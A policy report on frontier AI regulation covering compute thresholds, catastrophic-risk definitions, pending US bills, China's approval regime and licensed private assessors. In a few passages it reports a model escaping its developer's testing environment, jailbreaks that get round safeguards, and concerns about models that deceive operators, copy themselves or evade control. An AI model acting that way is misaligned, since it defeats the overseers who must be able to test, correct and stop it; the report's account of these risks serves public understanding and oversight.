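# Regulating frontier AI models: mandatory security assessments and the role of developers

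## What is being regulated and where the rules stand

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws, draft laws and voluntary agreements covering frontier models. These are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The developer is the company that trains the model, not the businesses that build products on it.

Much of the current dispute is about security assessments, which are structured examinations of what dangerous things a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how well the developer protects it against theft. US legislators disagree about whether a model should have to pass one before release, who should conduct it, and who may stop a release when the results are bad. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and they also work hard to influence these decisions. As of early December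 2026, no US statute requires a model to pass an assessment before release, though bills in Congress would.

### How the law picks out a frontier model

Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have mostly used training compute as a proxy. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, both apply to models above 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25.

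A rule of thumb gives the compute for an ordinary training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, also called weights. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

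Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, which is about the scale of the largest Llama 3.1 model that Meta released in 2024:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the European threshold and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. The developer would need about 42 trillion training tokens to cross the latter with a model of the same size.

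A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can do this calculation before training starts. California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Few measures of capability would do well on all three criteria.

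Compute is only a proxy for danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, so models that legislators would have wanted to cover can fall below a fixed threshold. The rule of thumb also describes only the main training run, while developers now do a good deal of further training. This includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. Both the California law and the House bill count this later training towards the threshold.

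The two texts differ on how to respond as the technology changes. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The official could therefore exempt companies whose models turn out to be harmless, but could not adjust the threshold to cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

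### The harms at issue

Legislators and developers worry about three kinds of harm. One is misuse, where a person uses a model to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. The cyber risk is already real. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography in early December 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed weaknesses that their models had found.

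Loss of control means that a model acts outside the limits its developer or user has set, and that they cannot readily stop it. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, gave an example in a 2026 press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. She said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week and reached systems it should never have touched.

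A model can also be stolen. Its weights are data, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. The Biden White House called weights "the most essential part of an AI system" when it announced its *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

US bills and state law gather the worst outcomes under the term catastrophic risk. In SB 53 this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

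- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The House bill uses nearly all of this wording, but it adds cyber weapons to the first item and replaces "expert-level" help with help that is not publicly available. Both texts exclude information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

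This definition is narrow. It probably excludes a model that helps criminals steal small sums from a million people in separate frauds, because no single incident is large enough. It also excludes discrimination and job losses, which the frontier bills mostly leave to other laws.

Theft of the weights is not on the list either. It falls under a second term, "critical safety incident", which means an event that developers must report. Under SB 53, unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition for either event. The difference matters a good deal for theft, because a stolen model is unlikely to injure anyone on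 the day it is stolen, when a warning would be most useful.

### Five tools

Proposals for regulating frontier models draw on five tools, usually several at once.

- Disclosure obliges a developer to publish or report how it manages risk, and leaves it free to release the model.
- Assessment brings in an examiner, who may come from a government body or from an independent assessor (an outside organization that evaluates models and safeguards).
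- Under approval regulation, a developer may not release a model until a public authority has agreed.
- An emergency order lets the government suspend or restrict a model that it finds imminently dangerous, with release lawful until then.
- Liability makes a developer pay for harm after the fact and leaves the choice of precautions largely to the company.

An assessment can stop a release only if someone has the power to act on a bad result. If the law requires approval, the developer must wait for the government to agree before releasing a model, whereas if the government relies on emergency orders, the developer can release the model unless officials make a case for stopping it.

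### From voluntary commitments to bills in Congress

The first US rules were promises by AI companies that specified no penalty for breaking them. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to test their systems for security before release, partly with independent experts. The companies also agreed to protect unreleased weights and to publicly report their systems' capabilities and limitations.

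In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the federal government when they trained models using more than 10^26 operations, and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the new administration's priority as winning a global AI race, particularly against China, and removing regulation it considered burdensome.

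States acted in the meantime. California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed the milder SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), called it the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. New York passed a comparable law, the RAISE Act. Illinois legislators had passed a bill, SB 315, by early June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

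Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unusually strong abilities in finding and exploiting software flaws, changed the mood in Washington. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had by then spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a federal AI bill that would preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that the Mythos announcement was the reason, according to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research group.

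Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, came out at the start of June. It would have preempted state laws for three years, and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23 the pair, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, introduced its frontier-model provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. The bill kept preemption, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the kind of law the preemption targeted.

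By September, Congress was working on several AI proposals. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven House bills had reached the floor. Senator Maria Cantwell had released a framework by early October. Londono (2026) responded in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal law would help only if it replaced the patchwork of state rules.

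Three federal proposals under discussion in early December would not preempt stronger state laws, although preemption had looked necessary for any federal bill. They are a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues, who welcome all three, call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Each proposal would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who does the testing and whether a developer needs permission in advance.

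The shift may reflect the bills' sponsors as much as Congress as a whole. Obernolte co-led the original FRONTIER Act and has not formally joined the new one. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three bills.

### What binds developers in December 2026

None of these proposals is law. The House referred the original FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee, among others, and LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *US HB9925* (2026), listed it as pending there in September. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues still described the field as bills and drafts.

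In the United States, the clearest binding rules on frontier safety are state rules. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they test for and address severe risks. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. California can seek civil penalties for violations. The state enforces disclosure duties, and a developer that meets them does not need approval to release a model. The EU AI Act and China's rules already bind developers that operate in those jurisdictions.

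Federal policy comes from the executive branch. The order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release and expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Export controls, by contrast, are compulsory, and the Commerce Department used them that same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

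In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a new accord with the White House. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign. The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The hiring deadline goes further than the 2023 commitments did, but a company could meet it without anyone having examined a model.

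The government's testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its name and position are unsettled. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and says officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Whoever gets the power to block a model may depend on this center for the evidence.

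Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats will control. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if it were signed in January 2027, it would not take full effect until the middle of 2028.

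## The case for government approval before release

Approval regulation is the strictest tool under discussion, and few people in Washington propose it in pure form. But the same reasoning supports several milder bills, and a version of approval regulation has been law in China since 2023.

An early and detailed statement came from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by 24 researchers. Two of its six lead authors worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. They considered a licence to release a frontier model, and possibly a second licence to develop one. The argument, as its supporters now make it, has four premises:

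1. Some harms from a released model cannot be undone.
2. The developer bears only part of the cost of those harms.
3. A developer that waits loses ground to competitors that do not.
4. Only a government can see classified information about threats and bind every developer.

If all four claims are true, neither a developer's own judgment nor penalties after the fact are enough, and someone with public authority has to decide beforehand whether a model can be released.

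### Harms that cannot be undone

A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights or a thief copies them. Anderljung and colleagues call this the proliferation problem. When they wrote, the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. Competitors also catch up without any leak. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Google DeepMind had a model that outperformed it.

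Developers do not always know what a model can do when they release it. Users of early language models, for example, found that telling a model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. Users also keep finding ways around safeguards, including prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Because a dangerous ability may come to light only after release, and release may be irreversible, models should be tested for such abilities beforehand.

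The premise is strongest for models with published weights and weaker for models that stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw those. Anderljung and colleagues themselves advise developers to keep the ability to do so at short notice, and the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. But withdrawal does not undo everything, since a user who already has working instructions for a pathogen will still have them after the model goes offline.

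A thief can also take a model before its release, in which case an approval that applies only at release comes too late. Anderljung and colleagues considered a development licence partly for this reason. A developer might have to show that it could protect its model's weights, and carry out a risk assessment before starting a new training run. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organization Apollo Research, similarly recommended required evaluations during development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

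### The costs to others and the pressure to release

The cost premise can be put in numbers. Let p be the probability that a release leads to a catastrophe, H the total harm, and A the most that the company can lose, which is roughly what it is worth. The expected losses are then:

- for society, p × H;
- for the company, at most p × A, if A is smaller than H.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1 in 1,000, H is $1 trillion and A is $100 billion. Society's expected loss is then $1 billion, while the company's is at most $100 million. Now suppose that more testing would remove the risk but cost the company $300 million in delayed sales. The company does better by releasing at once, even though waiting is better for society unless the delay costs customers more than $700 million.

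A company that releases a model does not bear all the costs of the harm it may cause, but it does not capture all the benefits either. The mismatch between private and public costs therefore does not prove that companies release models too early. It does show why supporters of approval doubt that lawsuits are enough, since a court can make a company pay for the harm it caused only up to what the company owns.

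Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, raised the problem of incentives on the Senate floor in September, asking whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves rather than maximize shareholder profit (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). In a letter to Senate leaders that month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations called for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They did not ask for government approval of each model, and one could accept the argument about incentives and still support only standards and audits.

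Competition makes restraint harder even for a company that wants it. If one developer spends three extra months on testing and its rival does not, the rival may take its customers. Each might accept the delay if the law required it of both.

The assurance does not extend to foreign developers. At the September hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. The United States could stop a foreign company from selling a model there, but it would struggle to keep out model weights that anyone can download. One response is an international agreement. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a deal with China that would require both countries' models to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Without such a deal, the argument from competition supports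 a US rule only while US developers are far enough ahead to give up some of their lead.

### What only a government can do

An examiner checking whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon needs to know which details are secret and which are already in textbooks. A private company may not know this, and the government has good reasons not to share it. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Democratic Senate aide said that testing for biological or nuclear weapons design might need national security expertise. The aide also thought outside testers might be well suited to examining whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape their test environments. The premise about classified information therefore holds for part of an assessment, probably the part with the fewest qualified examiners.

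Binding every developer takes legal authority, not knowledge, and in the United States that authority could come from the states as well as the federal government. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that if Congress does not act, the states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens. A large state can influence a company that wants to sell there, but it has no access to classified federal threat information unless Washington shares it.

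The four premises justify approval only if officials can also tell a dangerous model from a safe one, well enough and soon enough for their decision to improve on the company's. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023, and warned that a regulator without enough expertise may come to depend on the companies it oversees.

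### Amodei's comparison with aviation

By 2026 Anthropic, one of the main developers, had decided that the evidence justified regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Frontier models, he wrote, should go through technical testing and auditing, and the government should block or reverse the release of any that do not meet high safety standards.

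This was a change of position. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee biological and autonomy risks but not exactly what form they would take or how best to test for them, so it supported laws requiring disclosure instead. Citing the company's own voluntary safety policy, he feared that under a fixed list of requirements, items that turned out to matter little could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks went unlisted. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed Washington that spring.

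His proposal has these parts:

- A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block or deter the release of a model whose risks it found unacceptable after that testing. The power would cover only the four risks, with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.
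- The testers could be a government agency, or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.
- Developers would have to protect their weights to strong security standards and report safety incidents promptly.

Anthropic's company page *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes the legislative framework that it released with the essay of the same title. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios judged that the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

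Amodei's proposal is looser than the aviation law it has been compared to. The FAA must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, whereas Amodei asked for compulsory testing and a government power to block a release. Under such a system, developers could be free to release a model unless the government objected, rather than having to wait for approval. He left room for stricter rules, writing that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes.

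### How well the comparisons hold

Aviation and medicine show that an industry can function when a regulator must approve its products before release. Whether this would work for AI depends on what the regulator has to decide.

| | Airliner | Medicine | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator checks | The design, the factory and each finished aircraft, against detailed rules | The company's evidence, mainly clinical trials, for a stated use | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and security, by methods still under development |
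| What counts as failure | A catastrophic failure condition likelier than about one in a billion flight hours | Benefits that do not outweigh the risks for that use | No agreed threshold |
| Range of uses | Narrow | Narrow on the label, though US doctors may prescribe more widely | Almost any task involving text or code |
| Changes after approval | Major design changes need fresh approval | Major changes to the product or its approved uses need fresh approval | Frequent updates by the developer, plus customers' own training and tools |

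The most serious difference is the missing threshold. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the US government sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own safeguards, and has nothing comparable for AI. It proposes that government agencies and national laboratories publish a common hazard scale within six months. Legal definitions of catastrophic risk describe an outcome, such as more than 50 deaths, but an examiner with a set of test scores still has to judge whether the model makes that outcome likely enough to keep it off the market.

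Aircraft engineers can work with a number as small as one in a billion because they know how often parts fail and can calculate how failures combine. Nobody is usually trying to make the part fail. A model's safeguards have opponents. Suppose that a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts to get dangerous help, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

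1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so the independence assumption probably flatters the safeguard. A low failure rate in an examiner's sample may say little about what happens when a determined group spends a month on the problem.

Frontier models are also harder to test than drugs because they have so many uses. A drug company seeks approval to treat a particular disease, and its trials can test the drug for that use. Anderljung and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to test a general-purpose model exhaustively. The same ability can also be good or bad depending on who uses it. One of their examples is an assistant that can help create vaccines but could also, without strong safeguards, predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity.

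They therefore proposed a range of decisions instead of a pass or fail. A model with no severe risk would face no extra restrictions. If examiners found nothing severe but remained notably uncertain, the developer might release the model while limiting who could receive the weights and monitoring it for perhaps 12 months. A model with some dangerous uses and some safe ones would need strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. Only a model with severe risks that nobody could confidently reduce would stay unreleased. This is more realistic than a single pass mark, but most of the hard cases would fall in the middle, where officials would have a lot of discretion.

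The regulator would have to review the same model repeatedly as its developer updated it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a light reassessment about every three months and another before any large update, though they acknowledged that someone would have to define "large". Aviation has a similar rule, but aircraft makers do not make major design changes every few months.

An AI regulator would also have to make decisions within weeks. Amodei, who wanted drug regulators to move faster, wrote that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the US or European regulatory process. A wait that long would amount to a ban on a frontier model, since the model would be obsolete before anyone could buy it.

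Weak tests count against any rule that makes release depend on a test result, whoever does the testing. Some people nonetheless take the lack of good tests as a reason to keep the government out of testing. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that Congress should license private verifiers instead of paying a government center to run the tests, because the tests do not exist yet. Private verifiers would also lack those tests at first.

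The analogies are stronger on the burden of proof. In both industries the company must produce the evidence before it may sell, and uncertainty counts against it. Anderljung and colleagues also mention two precedents that fit frontier AI more closely than airliners do. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before its test flights, even though it is not in commercial service. The Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who possess certain dangerous germs or toxins to register, follow handling rules and accept inspections. Because that program regulates possession, it can address theft in a way that approval at release cannot.

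The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's own engineers when it certified the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the fleet for well over a year, which they could do because the aircraft were all in known places and their owners obeyed the order. If a released model's weights had been copied, regulators would not know where all the copies were and could not rely on the people holding them to obey.

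### Proposals in the Senate

US senators have mostly used the argument for government approval without proposing to require it. The closest proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Department of Energy would set up a testing program within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes deployment as conditional on compliance. Taking part in a test is a weaker condition than passing one, but it would still let the government examine every covered model before customers had it.

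The program would assess a wide range of incidents. According to Roll Call's account of the September 2026 hearing, these include loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries, and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. No laboratory test can show whether a model will erode the labor market. More recently, Hawley made a narrower case for testing in a Washington Post op-ed on September 29, 2026. He called for mandatory pre-deployment testing on national security grounds, a position that puts him at odds with much of his party.

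Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, moved towards a stronger rule in July when he introduced the Secure AI Development Act. Sen. Warner's office (2026) presented it as a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced models. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) shows how limited the mandate was. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to their models, including the weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before release. A developer that refused could face fines of at least $100,000 a day. But release would not depend on the agency finishing its tests, and developers would not have to fix any problems it found.

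His September bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, went further. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for those that posed an imminent threat to national security. The July package had only a voluntary system for reporting incidents.

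As Roll Call describes the bill, the board's power would come mainly from setting standards rather than approving each release. A developer could in principle release a model on day 46, at its own legal risk if the model did not comply. The review period could still be a burden, because a developer with six covered releases a year would have a model under review for up to 270 days of that year if the reviews did not overlap. The burden would depend largely on whether an update counted as a new model.

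On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with differing state rules, stressed the race with China, and warned against legislating hastily or behind closed doors.

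The complaint about haste had some merit, since the bill did not yet have a number and unanimous consent would have skipped the recorded vote. The objection about authority is more fundamental, because a board that sets the standards and examines the models has a lot of power over a few companies, particularly while the standards are vague. Cruz was open to some regulation. He was working on a catastrophic-risk bill with Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and Semafor reported that their bill was seen as the only one with a chance before 2027. One senator's objection is also weak evidence of how a vote would have gone. Warner said he had not spoken to any member of either party who thought Congress did not need to act, and he promised to keep pushing.

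Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published her framework on October 7. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for frontier models, including open-source ones, and the government and third parties would test models continuously. Independent auditors would check whether developers complied. Systems that have dangerous capabilities, or that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, would receive closer review.

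Continuous testing handles frequent updates better than a single inspection before launch. But neither continuous testing nor the framework, which has no legislative text, settles what happens when a model does badly. A committee aide said that enforcement would be worked out in negotiations and might include civil or criminal penalties. Even so, Cantwell had moved some way from her position earlier in 2026, when she co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards.

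### Approval in China

China already requires clearance before a public launch. The main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". Regulators have applied that phrase broadly enough to cover ordinary public chatbots. Organizations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China are exempt.

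The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The provider assesses its own service, or hires an outside body to do so, against a technical document called TC260-003. China's cybersecurity standards committee published it in February 2024, and a national standard followed in 2025.
2. The provider sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, with supporting material such as its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
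3. Provincial officials review the material and may test the service themselves before passing the application to the national office.
4. If the national office accepts the filing, the service can launch, and the provider must display its filing number.

A provider cannot lawfully launch unless the regulator accepts its filing, so the filing is in effect a licence. The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision, and practitioners usually expect the process to take several months. The requirement has not stopped companies from launching products. The regulator reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year.

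TC260-003, unlike the American proposals, sets pass marks. It lists 31 risks, and the provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers them all. In a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a provider cannot pass by having its chatbot avoid politics. A provider also may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

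Most of this concerns what a chatbot says. Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "core socialist values", a list that begins with inciting the overthrow of the state and includes terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine more concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers. The general provisions address catastrophic risk in one sentence, which directs providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The document sets no test or pass mark for these catastrophic risks.

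China's regulator can set pass marks because it is measuring something comparatively easy. A reviewer can read an answer and check it against a list of forbidden content. A 90% success rate may be tolerable for political embarrassment, but it would be useless for pathogen design, where one good answer could be enough to cause serious harm. The trigger for review also fits poorly with the argument from irreversible harm, because the rules apply to services for the Chinese public. A company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without this assessment, and publishing the model's weights may not require one either.

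## The case for licensed private assessors

China's authorities set the pass marks for AI services and decide who has met them. Supporters of licensed private assessors want the government to do less of this technical work. It would decide how much risk is acceptable, license several outside organizations to check whether developers stay within that limit, require each developer to hire one, and withdraw the licence of any assessor that did the job badly.

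The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private assessors. This approach appeals to people who want outsiders to scrutinize AI companies but doubt that a government agency could recruit enough experts to do it. However, a company that chooses and pays its own assessor may end up with a lenient one. Evidence from other industries suggests that this happens, and that changing who picks and pays the assessor helps.

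### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023, since revised), which starts from two shortcomings in existing AI rules.

Hadfield and Clark call one problem with AI regulation the technical deficit. Canada's toy regulations specify exactly how to test a doll's fabric. The fabric fails if, when held at 45 degrees, it ignites within a second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. AI rules mostly require developers to assess and reduce risks, without specifying how to measure a risk or how much of it is acceptable. Governments hope that industry standards bodies will supply the detail, but Hadfield and Clark think this is unlikely. An international standard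 for managing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to adopt an AI policy and assess the impact of its systems, but leaves the technical detail to the company.

The other shortcoming is a democratic deficit. How much risk the public should bear is a political question, but the engineers who write industry standards mostly work for the companies that will use them. The public may not even be able to read these standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share copies.

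Their alternative would work roughly as follows:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits.
3. Each business that the rules cover must sign up with one of them and follow its requirements.
4. The private regulators compete for customers by offering cheaper or less burdensome methods, but not by delivering less safety.
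5. The government checks whether they are achieving the outcome, and can take away their licences if they are not.

The purpose of a market in assessments is to attract investment. Hadfield and Clark note that after the 2008 financial crisis, governments imposed heavy reporting duties on banks, and private firms built software to automate the work. They hope for something similar in AI. Developers now do most of their own red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Under this proposal, some of that work would move to independent firms, which could sell the same tools to several developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that competing private bodies could try out different kinds of regulation, and that AI agents might let a small staff do much more regulatory work.

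The proposal depends on step 5, and catastrophic risk is where that step is hardest. A government can count car accidents. It cannot learn much from counting AI catastrophes, because even a bad assessor would usually have none on its record. Suppose that the models one assessor approves have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that those a careless rival approves have a 1% chance. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is

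- for the careful assessor, 0.999^10 ≈ 99%;
- for the careless one, 0.99^10 ≈ 90%.

The careless assessor is ten times as dangerous as the careful one, but after a decade the two would most likely have identical records. To tell them apart, a government would have to inspect their work, which takes some of the expertise it hoped to avoid hiring.

### Fathom and AVERI

Fathom, a US nonprofit, adapted the idea for legislation. It calls the licensed bodies independent verification organizations, the term the FRONTIER Act uses. It argues mainly that a specialist organization can update its tests within weeks, while a legislature cannot rewrite a technical standard every time models change.

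Fathom initially favored a voluntary system that rewarded developers for joining. It backed SB 813, a 2025 California bill whose original version would have given certified developers a defense against some lawsuits. That gives a company little reason to join if it does not expect to lose a lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act would instead make assessment compulsory for the largest developers.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that making companies publish more will not be enough. Many of the details that matter are confidential for good reason, and most readers could not interpret them anyway. Financial auditors deal with the same problem by reading a company's private records and publishing a conclusion that investors can rely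 on.

Some supporters of licensed private assessors want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security and the models it never releases. They also want each finding to lapse once the facts behind it change, because a conclusion about an AI system can be out of date within days.

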